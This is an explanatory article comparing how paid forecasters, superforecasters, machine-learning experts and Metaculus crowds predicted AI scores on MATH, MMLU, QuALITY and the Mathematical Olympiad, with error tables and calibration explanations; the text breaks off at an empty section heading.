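# Did different groups of forecasters make the same errors about AI benchmarks?

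## The forecasters, the tests and what it means to err in one direction

AI benchmarks are fixed sets of problems on which researchers score AI systems to compare them with one another and with people. Since 2021, several organisations have paid or invited people to forecast the best score any system will reach on a test by a given date, or the year in which a system will first pass a given score. Many of those dates have passed. Once someone has judged a question's outcome by rules fixed in advance, the question is resolved and its forecasts can be compared with the result.

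In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind. For MATH, a collection of school competition problems, they expected the best score in June 2022 to be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that he and the other experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. The same year, the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models had surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people.

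These forecasters differ in training and method. If they all erred in the same direction, they may have shared a mistaken premise about AI, or a single event that none of them could have foreseen may have caused all the errors. Telling these explanations apart requires forecasts on many questions and a careful definition of error.

### Forecasts and their errors

A forecast here is a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of probability over the values the outcome could take. Suppose the best system scores 20% on some test today, and a forecaster called Ana gives the following distribution for the best score a year from now.

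| Score | 22% | 26% | 30% | 36% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probability that the result falls below it | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |

Her median forecast is 30%, meaning she thinks the result is equally likely to be above or below that value. Her 90% interval runs from 22% to 50%, with a 5% chance on each side. At the end of the year, the outcome percentile is the share of her distribution below the actual result. A result of 36% would be at her 75th percentile, which is higher than she expected but not unusual, while a result of 58% would be above her 95th percentile.

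Ben's median is also 30%, but he gave a one-in-ten chance to scores above 58%. The same result misses both medians by 28 points, yet it falls at Ben's 90th percentile, inside his interval. Misses of the same size in points can therefore have different outcome percentiles, and evaluations of real forecasts sometimes use one measure and sometimes the other. Points have a further defect on a test that stops at 100%, because someone whose median is 90% cannot be more than 10 points too low, however badly they misjudged the technology.

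Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals contain the result about nine times in ten, and about one result in twenty lands above her 95th percentile. One result in the far tail is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration, but several in a row on unrelated questions are strong evidence. Steinhardt thinks most novice forecasters underestimate how wide a 95% interval needs to be. A forecaster can also err in one direction even when her intervals are wide enough. If twenty results all land between her 60th and 90th percentiles, every one is inside her 90% interval, but her medians were all too low.

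The directional error of a forecast is the actual score minus the median forecast. If it is positive, AI did better than expected and the forecast was too slow; if it is negative, the forecast was too fast. On MATH in June 2022, the actual score was 50.3 and the median forecast was 12.7, so the forecast was 37.6 points too slow. For questions about dates the sign is reversed, because a forecast is too slow when the event happens before the median year. Even a good forecaster will normally make small errors in both directions. In July 2022 Steinhardt recorded his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result came in at his 41st percentile and the result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at his 66th, so he was slightly too fast on MATH and slightly too slow on MMLU.

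A 2023 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions from July 2021 that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect too much progress.

### Three groups with overlapping members

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so. Strictly, the term means people whom Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, has picked for their scores, but some people use it for anyone with a good general record. Planned Obsolescence calls the Hypermind forecasters of 2021 superforecasters, and so does Steinhardt in his 2023 ranking. A participant who commented on Steinhardt's post thought the Hypermind traders were less informed than other forecasters. "Paid forecasters" is a safer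 description, and their errors are weaker evidence about superforecasters in the strict sense than the label suggests.

Organisers recruit the machine-learning experts because they do research in the field. Few of these experts register predictions unasked, so much of what people say about the views of "the experts" before 2022 comes from informal remarks. In 2022, Steinhardt's impression was that experts were even further off than the Hypermind forecasters. A year later, the experts who had entered formal numbers for a small reward did better than the generalists. He attributed this partly to effort and partly to selection, since an expert who bothers to register a forecast is more likely to be right.

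The rationalist-linked forecasters are harder to define. The term covers people and teams connected to LessWrong (a web forum about reasoning and AI), the effective altruism movement and AI-safety circles; the forecasting team Samotsvety is the best-known example. The group has no formal membership, and organisers seldom recruit for it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, sorted its participants into superforecasters and domain experts, so any LessWrong regulars who took part were counted as one or the other.

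The groups overlap. One person can be a superforecaster, have an account on the forecasting site Metaculus and write for LessWrong, and will be counted in whichever group an organiser is studying. Steinhardt is an expert by profession, and LessWrong carries the posts in which he scores his forecasts. The participant who was unimpressed by Hypermind had entered both that contest and the XPT. This person skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did; some forecasters work with the systems they are asked about. Members of one group also read the work of others. At least one XPT participant cited Steinhardt's account of the 2022 miss as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

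Metaculus needs separate treatment for the same reason. Anyone can register there, and the site uses its own formula to combine forecasts into one aggregate. Steinhardt ended his 2023 post by urging both AI experts and superforecasters to enter their predictions on it. Its median comes from a mixed crowd, so when it is compared with one of the three groups, members of that group may have contributed to both forecasts.

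### The tests

The MATH problems come from American high-school contests such as the AMC and the AIME. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) collects 12,500 of them and sets 5,000 aside for testing. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he can choose. Two yellows make one pair and two different colours out of four make six, so the answer is 7. A program compares the system's final answer with the correct one, allowing for differences in format such as 0.5 for 1/2. Nobody marks the working, so a lucky answer earns full credit.

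To get a rough measure of human performance, the MATH team gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. The best language model scored 6.9%. Extrapolating from the gains made by larger models, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%. They called this impractical and said that large improvements would require new algorithms. They published these views a few months before the Hypermind contest opened.

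Which score counts as the best depends on the question's rules. In August 2023 GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH with a tool that let it run code, and commenters under Steinhardt's post argued over whether that should resolve the Metaculus question. One pointed out that a clarification from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, because a program that tries a thousand options makes many AIME problems trivial. The dispute is now moot because, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), OpenAI's o1 came close to perfect accuracy in December 2024.

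MMLU is a multiple-choice exam from a largely overlapping team. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes its 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine, mostly taken from practice papers for real exams. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Forecasts usually start from the 43.9% scored by GPT-3, the largest model the team tested, although a much smaller model that its makers had tuned on other question-answering data scored 48.9%. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, for which the team used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where an exam publishes one (about 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and made educated guesses for the rest.

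The best systems have since passed that mark. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) traces the best scores from GPT-3's 43.9% to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 91.8% for o1 in late 2024. Developers have largely stopped reporting scores on both tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that several models score above 90% on MMLU and that results on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, are also near the maximum. It finds that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report neither, but cautions that a developer may leave out a test because of cost or positioning. Still, with scores this close to the maximum, a new forecast of the top score on either test is unlikely to miss by much.

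The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for people under 20 that has taken place almost every year since 1959. Contestants face six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and human graders mark a full written proof, so a correct final answer alone earns little. The medals serve as the human reference level. In 2025 around 10% of contestants won gold and five had perfect scores, according to Dawn. In 2026 seven of 666 had perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026). The organisers set the medal cutoffs each year based on the results, so the score needed for a forecast of "gold" to come true depends on how strong the contestants are and how hard the problems are.

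AI systems went from just below that mark to a perfect score in two years. In 2024 Google's systems earned a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, after two to three days of work. In 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the IMO certified Google DeepMind's result, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. This difference matters when a forecasting question requires official marking. At the 2026 contest the Chinese company Xiaohongshu (RedNote) scored 42, the first perfect score by an AI model according to *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026). Huawei announced the same result. AFP notes that the companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and that they had to submit their answers within a time limit.

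*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia system built from openly released models. Official graders gave it 30 points, fewer than some other systems received but one above the gold cutoff. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models' attempts at the same six problems outside the official process. Claude Fable 5 solved all six, according to another AI model's grading, which three past medallists then reviewed. The weaker models failed Problem 3 in all eighteen of their runs with software agents.

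### Direction, correlation and bias

Several groups show a shared direction when they miss on the same side of the same question. Two groups show an error correlation when their errors rise and fall together across many questions. Groups have a common bias when they all tend to miss in the same direction across many independent questions.

The MATH result of June 2022 is evidence that forecasters' errors shared a direction, but it does not establish a common bias. In the comments on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, a forecaster's LessWrong review of past predictions, one reader reasoned that since all the forecasts had expected things to happen later than they did, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Another commenter advised against updating much on so few data points, arguing that MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average AI question on Metaculus,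 but not by enough to outweigh an earlier analysis that had leaned weakly the other way. The two tests are also not independent data points, since a better general-purpose language model raises the score on both.

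## Paid forecasts of MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt's research group accepted forecasts for its contest on Hypermind from August to the end of September 2021. The contest covered MATH, MMLU and two tests of computer vision. Something Something v2 measures whether a system can recognise what happens in a video. The other vision test measures robustness, as the share of small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection that a system still labels correctly after an attacker has slightly altered each one to trick it. For each test, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two further sets of questions concerned the computing power that countries and organisations would use.

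Each test had a prize pool of $5,000 across the four dates. The whole contest offered $30,000, rising from $3,000 for the 2022 questions to $12,000 for those of 2025. Hypermind typically pays its forecasters by a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster the highest expected payment when she reports the probabilities she believes. A simple rule of this kind sets the penalty as the square of the gap between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose Ana thinks an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she reports 90% to look decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Rules for whole distributions follow the same principle, so a participant who thought a very high MATH score possible had a reason to put some probability on it.

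*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives fairly generous rules for what counted as a score. A system could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it in any way that did not use the test set. The system did not have to be publicly available, but its score had to appear in a published paper or through a laboratory's official channel. Steinhardt himself would decide doubtful cases on MATH.

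The results for June 2022 were as follows. Errors are in percentage points.

| Test | Median forecast | Result | Directional error | Result inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 (too slow) | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 (too slow) | No |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 (too slow) | Yes |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 (too fast) | Yes |

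Retellings often omit the last row, which shows that progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than the crowd expected. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety properties lagged. One result 3.8 points below the median, and inside the interval, is weak evidence for such a general claim. It is more useful as a check on the forecasters. The same people, using the same tool in the same weeks, made two small errors in opposite directions on the vision tests and two large errors in the same direction on the tests used for language models. A general reluctance to expect progress would not produce that pattern, which indicates that the crowd's trouble was with language models.

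The sizes of these errors need careful interpretation because a best score can stay the same or rise but cannot fall. When the contest opened, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The median forecast of 12.7% could therefore be at most 5.8 points too fast, but up to 87.3 points too slow. Forecasts for any new and difficult test have a similar imbalance, so the average error in points will lean towards "too slow" even among forecasters who are too fast about half the time.

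The crowd had expected progress on MATH to speed up later. Its median forecasts were 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025, so the score that Google's new language model Minerva achieved in June 2022 came about three years early. In *Minerva*, a message to a chat forum for theorem-proving researchers, Wu (2022) listed among the model's achievements a score "which was predicted to happen in 2025".

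### What other forecasters expected

In 2021 the crowd looked optimistic. Steinhardt wrote that August that its median of 52% for 2025 was a big update for him, since the best system could then solve only one problem in fourteen. He was not sure his own range would have included 50%. He called it "wild" that the crowd's curve, if it continued, would reach 80% by about 2028, and he wondered how the forecasters had arrived at their numbers. He expected less progress than the crowd, which itself expected too little, but the size of his error can't be measured because he registered no distribution of his own.

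Eli Lifland, a contest participant, published his forecasts. He was a member of Samotsvety and ranked first on the leaderboard of INFER, another forecasting platform. Steinhardt and others have called him a superforecaster, but Lifland has pointed out that he isn't one in the strict sense, and he fits better among the rationalist-linked forecasters. He expected slower AI progress than the crowd on every question about its speed. He called MATH an extremely challenging dataset, doubted the crowd's figure for 2025, and thought Steinhardt deferred too much to a contest that anyone could enter. The 50.3% result was even further out in the tail of Lifland's distribution for 2022 than in the tail of the crowd's.

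In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland reports that he finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round, slightly above the middle, despite missing badly on MATH and MMLU. He could have kept that rank after missing badly on two of the six questions only if most of the field had missed them too. He then moved his median year for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a harder test, from 2047 to 2033. Systems reached the gold-medal score in 2025, about eight years before his revised median.

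Steinhardt had also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety as a check on the crowd. He paid the team about $2,500 and chose it for its record and its interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best system would score above 50.3% on MATH in 2026, a score Google reached in 2022. The team's median for 2026 was therefore below 50.3%, lower than the Hypermind crowd's median of 52% for 2025.

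On MATH, the paid crowd, two rationalist-linked sources and one machine-learning professor all erred in the same direction, and the crowd's generalists erred least. This is much weaker evidence than four separate observations would be, because Lifland belonged to Samotsvety, he and Steinhardt had both seen the crowd's numbers when they wrote down their doubts, and everyone started from the same few results on a test that was a few months old.

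### Faults in the contest

A result can also be surprising because the contest was badly run. In July 2022, Steinhardt listed several ways the contest might have hurt its forecasters' accuracy, and he returned to the subject in an invited talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

Participants complained most often about Hypermind's input tool, which limited how widely they could spread a distribution. The limit differed from question to question. Lifland said he would have made all his distributions much wider, and he advised readers to look mostly at his medians. Such a limit makes intervals too narrow, so an ordinary miss can look extreme, but it does not stop forecasters from choosing a higher median.

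On MATH, the tool's limit on standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) made little difference to him, because his distribution for 2022 had not reached it. He would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves, as Metaculus allows, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. His notes on MMLU from the time, however, include the question "Why is the max SD so low???", and he gave a 40% chance that the result would have landed inside his 90% interval without the limit. The tool may therefore explain part of why the MMLU result looked so extreme, but it does not explain the 10.4-point error in the median.

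A participant who commented under *AI forecasting two years in* also remembered that the tool plotted the current best score, and guessed that the plot pulled uninformed forecasters downwards. If so, it would have lowered medians as well as narrowing intervals. The Samotsvety forecast is some evidence that this was not the main cause. The team used a different tool, Elicit, which did not restrict the shape of the distribution, and still forecast lower scores than the crowd.

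The forecasters were poorly paid. Steinhardt estimated that 60 to 70 people shared each pool of $5,000, which comes to about $80 per person for a test and $20 for a single date. Pay was even lower for 2022. If that year's six questions split the $3,000 evenly, each had $500 to distribute, or roughly $8 per forecaster, which is too little to pay for a day's research. But Samotsvety received about three hundred times as much for one forecast and did no better. A single commissioned forecast is not a controlled comparison, and a well-paid crowd might have come closer, but Samotsvety's result makes low pay an unlikely explanation for an error of 37.6 points.

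Steinhardt later conceded that the forecasters Hypermind supplied did not seem especially good at questions about AI, or had not tried hard. He added that the AI-focused forecasters he had used as a check were also surprised. Open Philanthropy funded the contest, and he guessed that without its money he would have used Good Judgment instead. Superforecasters in the strict sense therefore never forecast these questions as a group, so the contest cannot show how they would have done in 2021.

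The most interesting possible excuse for the forecasters is the timing of the MATH record. Dyer and Gur-Ari announced Minerva for Google in *Minerva* (2022), a blog post dated 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt had heard that this was pure coincidence. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the announcement, gives 6.9% as the previous best published score. If Google had waited one more day, the outcome would presumably have been 6.9%, and the crowd's median would have been 5.8 points too high instead of far too low.

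The excuse is a good one for the sign of the error on that single question, but the forecast still underestimated what AI could do. Minerva reached 50.3% by sampling 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer. With a single attempt it scored 33.6%, still far above the crowd's median of 12.7%. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, the latest language model that OpenAI offered to the public at the time, and it scored 19.1%. A publicly available model could therefore already beat the crowd's median before Minerva appeared, but no one had published its score. The excuse doesn't help the crowd's forecast for the following year, where a single day matters little. Its 2021 median for June 2023 was 21%, and the result was 69.6%, an error of 48.6 points.

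The timing of new records does not excuse the crowd's error on MMLU. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* lists the records by date. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60.0% on 8 December 2021, little more than two months after the contest closed, and that was already above the crowd's median forecast for June 2022. DeepMind's Chinchilla raised the record to 67.5% on 29 March 2022, and it stayed there until the question resolved.

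On a new benchmark that few laboratories have tried, the record can stay unchanged for more than a year and then rise by forty points in a day. Someone who forecasts the best score on a given date is therefore also forecasting when a laboratory will try the test and publish, and can be right about the technology but wrong about the date, or the other way round.

### After one surprise

Steinhardt then challenged machine-learning researchers to commit to numerical forecasts. On 17 July 2022 he published his own for June 2023, which came out of a one-hour meeting with his research group. Metaculus had opened a parallel pair of questions on 4 July that would resolve the same way as Hypermind's, and Hypermind's forecasters could revise their 2023 figures until 14 August. This left three sets of forecasts for the same two outcomes, all made after Minerva's surprising results.

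Steinhardt used that shock to forecast the MATH record for June 2023. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month between March 2021 and June 2022. Continuing at that rate would have taken it to 85.1%, but progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after an initial leap, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the technical improvements he thought likely also gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress, and noted that he had underestimated progress before and should perhaps adjust upwards. He then looked at the Metaculus median, which was 74%, and raised his own median to 73%.

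For MMLU he began by combining the strengths of two existing models. Chinchilla held the overall record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the 19 science and mathematics subjects out of 57, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points and reach 74.2%. Adding 10.8 points for a year of progress at three-quarters of the recent pace gave 85%, while adding a more cautious 5 points for known improvements gave 79.2%. After allowing for the chance that no strong new model would appear, he settled on 82%. This was already close to the Metaculus figure, so he did not adjust it.

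The medians from July 2022, set against the results of June 2023, look like this.

| Forecaster | MATH median | MATH error | MMLU median | MMLU error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |
| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | −4.4 | about 82% | about +4 |
| Result | 69.6% | | 86.4% | |

The forecasters had all erred in the same direction on MATH in 2022, but now Hypermind's forecasters still predicted too little progress while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd predicted too much. All three medians on MMLU were too low, though two of these errors were ordinary in size. The MATH and MMLU results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, which would be unremarkable for a well-calibrated forecaster.

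Hypermind's crowd did about as well as anyone on MATH. Its distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, so he rated it above his own. On MMLU the crowd failed for a second time. Grey and Segerie (2025) report in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, that most of its probability lay between 68% and 80%. The result was 86.4%. The crowd's median in July was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt thought researchers could get by combining the strengths of two models they already had. He said so publicly a month before the question closed. One participant wondered afterwards whether forecasts left over from 2021 had made the crowd's forecasts too low. That may be part of the explanation for MMLU, but it can't be most of it for MATH, where the crowd's median for 2023 had moved from 21% to 64.1%.

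The agreement between Steinhardt and Metaculus is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had deliberately moved his MATH forecast towards theirs. The Metaculus crowd's forecast later rose above 74%. The quartiles shown with the outcome on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* are 70.7%, 76.3% and 79.5%. The result was below the lowest quartile, so the crowd had put the chance of so low a score at less than one in four. A year after almost everyone had greatly underestimated progress on MATH, the most accurate crowd somewhat overestimated it.

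The errors were not all in the same direction, partly because of the MATH question's rule about training data. The researchers who set the MATH record of 69.6% had trained GPT-4 further on solutions to mathematical problems. They had also developed a better way to choose among several candidate answers, which added about ten points, but the higher score did not count because the method had been trained on data that the question's rules excluded. If it had counted, the outcome would have been close to 80%, above every median in the table, and all three forecasters would have underestimated progress on both tests.

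The errors shrank under either ruling. At 80%, the result would have been near the upper quartile of the Metaculus crowd and below Steinhardt's 80th percentile of 84%. Either way, the outcome was well within both forecasters' expectations, whereas in 2022 it had been far outside everyone's. One shock was enough for them to recover on both tests, though two questions are very few for judging a forecaster's calibration.

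Grey and Segerie write that in the follow-up contest for 2023 "forecasters again underestimated progress". This is true of Hypermind's forecasters but not of forecasters in general. The chapter cites Steinhardt's two percentiles as support, but he had overestimated progress on MATH. It also says that experts underpredicted progress even more, and quotes Steinhardt's remark that progress was significantly faster than forecasters expected, but he wrote that about the results of June 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reversed his view of the experts and ranked himself and the Metaculus crowd highest, describing both as well calibrated.

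### The questions for 2024 and 2025

It is unclear how Hypermind settled its questions for the last two dates. Metaculus closed its parallel question on MATH, which had 60 forecasters, on 29 June 2025 and had scheduled it to resolve at the end of August, but no one had entered the outcomes by October. Its question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), which had 47 forecasters, closed the same day and still had no outcomes entered in November. Without official outcomes, these questions do not count as resolved here.

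We can still say a good deal about them. A best score can only rise, so the record at one date is a minimum for every later date. These are the available medians.

| Forecast | Made in | For June 2024 | For June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, MATH | 2021 | 31% | 52% |
| Metaculus crowd, MATH | July 2022 | 83% | 88% |
| Metaculus crowd, MMLU | July 2022 | 88% | 93% |

The MATH record of June 2023 was already above both Hypermind figures. A separate question gives a better floor for 2025. *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) asked Metaculus users in December 2021 for the best score by 1 January 2025, and it resolved at 94.8%. Its terms were no looser than the contest's, since it did not allow calculators. The crowd's 2021 median was therefore at least 38.6 points too low for June 2024 and at least 42.8 points too low for June 2025. Steinhardt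 had thought 80% by 2028 was a wild prospect, but a system passed 80% three years early.

The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from just after Minerva held up much better. Its median of 88% on MATH for June 2025 was too low by at least 6.8 points. That is a substantial miss so close to the ceiling, because the crowd expected the best system to get about twelve problems in a hundred wrong and it got about five. It is unclear whether the crowd's median of 83% for June 2024 was too high or too low, because the record at that date was somewhere between 69.6% and 94.8%.

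The errors on MMLU were small, whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The record in June 2024 was between the 86.4% that GPT-4 scored in 2023 and the 91.8% that o1 reached in late 2024, so the crowd's forecast of 88% was off by less than four points. The median forecast for June 2025 was 93%, which was at most 1.2 points too high because o1 had already reached 91.8%. Steinhardt found the 93% forecast particularly striking in 2022, since it meant that one model would match specialists across a wide range of written exams.

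Steinhardt's 2023 evaluation covers only MATH and MMLU, which he called the most notable of the contest's four benchmarks, and the Metaculus questions that followed the contest cover the same two. Both leave out the two vision tests. One of these, adversarial CIFAR-10, was the only test on which the 2021 crowd had predicted faster progress than occurred, and there is no published score for the crowd's CIFAR-10 forecasts for later dates. The results people cite from this contest therefore come from tests on which AI had already done better than forecasters expected.

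## Superforecasters and experts on the same questions, including the mathematical olympiad

The paid forecasters on Hypermind were mostly not superforecasters in the strict sense. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) included questions about MATH and MMLU, which were answered by a large group made up mostly of superforecasters and by AI experts. The economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had applied in 2021 for money to run it, after finding no systematic survey of how likely people thought a global catastrophe was. Its best-known forecasts are about catastrophes by 2100 and can't be checked yet, but the organisers also asked about the next few years, partly to learn whether people who are accurate in the short run hold particular views about the long run. Many of those short-run questions have now resolved.

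### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear weapons, biological risks, climate or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work histories, and a third settled disagreements.

Karger, now the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. Next the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Everyone had to answer the questions about catastrophe. Each person also received a random subset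 of 45 shorter-run questions and could answer more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The second bonus was for questions that will not resolve for decades, such as those about 2100. The organisers could not yet reward accuracy on these, so they used other participants' answers as a stand-in for the outcome. The questions about 2024 did not need this, because their outcomes would soon be known.

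It is unclear whether the groups made the same errors because they had persuaded each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views on the long-run risks. On the shorter-run questions, Karger said, the organisers had too few early forecasts to compare with the final ones, which he called a flaw of the project. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that the team discussions were spread too thinly over 59 questions and stopped being useful after a couple of weeks.

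The expert figures also come from a self-selected group. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The XPT experts therefore overlap a good deal with the rationalist-linked forecasters. There were also few of them. Only five AI experts and around thirty superforecasters answered one question about general AI. If equally few experts answered the benchmark questions, one or two people could have shifted the expert median noticeably.

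Some participants were unimpressed by the others. One said that the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* defends the forecasters' competence by citing a question about natural plagues, where history suggests a chance of roughly 20% by 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, which seems reasonable given modern medicine. A few careless answers would also have little effect on a group's median, since it doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are.

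### MATH, MMLU and QuALITY

The organisers closed the forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with what had happened by then. For AI benchmarks, it gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

The chance of any exact score, such as 87.92%, is practically zero, so the probability given to the outcome here is the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. It equals 100 minus the outcome percentile. Ana, the invented forecaster from the beginning, put a 25% chance on scores above 36% and a 5% chance on scores above 50%. If the result is 43%, halfway between the two scores, a straight line between her points gives a probability of 15% and an outcome percentile of 85.

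The figures for MATH fit this reading. The AI experts' final forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. If they put 21.4% of their probability above the actual result, the result was between 80% and 95%, so their median was less than 15 points too low.

On this reading, the three benchmark questions came out as follows. QuALITY is a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension on long texts.

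| Test | Superforecasters' probability | Outcome percentile | AI experts' probability | Outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 91 | 21.4% | 79 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 93 | 25% | 75 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 80 | 43.5% | 57 |

All six percentiles are above 50, so both groups underestimated progress on all three tests. The experts' error on QuALITY is tiny, though, and a calibrated forecaster should see results like their other two about once in four or five questions. The superforecasters did worse on every test, but no result landed above their 95th percentile, whereas the 2022 results on MATH and MMLU landed above the Hypermind crowd's.

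On average, both groups' forecasts leaned low. A calibrated forecaster's probability above the result should average 50% over many questions, because results should land in the upper and lower halves of her distributions equally often. Across the three benchmarks, it averaged 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30.0% for the experts. The Institute reports averages of 9.7% and 24.6%, but these include a fourth question, about the mathematical olympiad, for which 50% is not the right comparison. Three tests are a small basis for either group's average, especially since all three benefit from better language models.

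In 2023 Steinhardt expected the XPT forecasts to do worse than they did. They concerned 2024, so he could not yet score them and used the current Metaculus forecast in place of the actual results. Metaculus put the chance that MMLU would end above the superforecasters' 95th percentile at 50%, and above the experts' at 30%. For MATH the chances were 25% and 15%. In the end neither result exceeded either group's 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also ranked the XPT's AI experts above its superforecasters, and that ranking held up. At about the same time, he had registered his own forecast for MATH in 2024. Its median was almost the same as the experts' (80.7%), but its 95th percentile was higher (97.5%), a difference he credited to practice at calibration.

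The superforecasters' initial MATH forecast, from the tournament's first stage, was far worse than their final one. Its 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. Half of them had submitted it by about July 2022, around the time Google announced Minerva's score of 50.3%. Anyone who knew about Minerva and still gave that forecast would have thought that two more years of work had only a one-in-twenty chance of adding five points. More likely, most of them still thought the record was 6.9%. Steinhardt acknowledged that they might have run out of time in the first stage, but he thought the number also showed poor intuitions about the technology. The AI experts' initial forecasts were much higher, perhaps because more of them had heard about Minerva before the deadline.

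By the final stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts enough to assign a 9.3% probability to the eventual result. Steinhardt's account of the Hypermind miss may have helped, since at least one participant cited it as a warning, but the final forecast was still too low. The revision shows how much a forecast on a new benchmark depends on knowing the latest score, which a generalist answering dozens of questions about plagues, missiles and hydrogen prices may not look up.

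The superforecasters also expected slower AI development than the experts on other questions. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, against $65 million for the experts. Rough estimates put the cost of training GPT-4 at about $60 million. The next two questions cannot be scored yet. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038 and the superforecasters by 2050. For advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, the experts' median year was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

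### The other resolved questions

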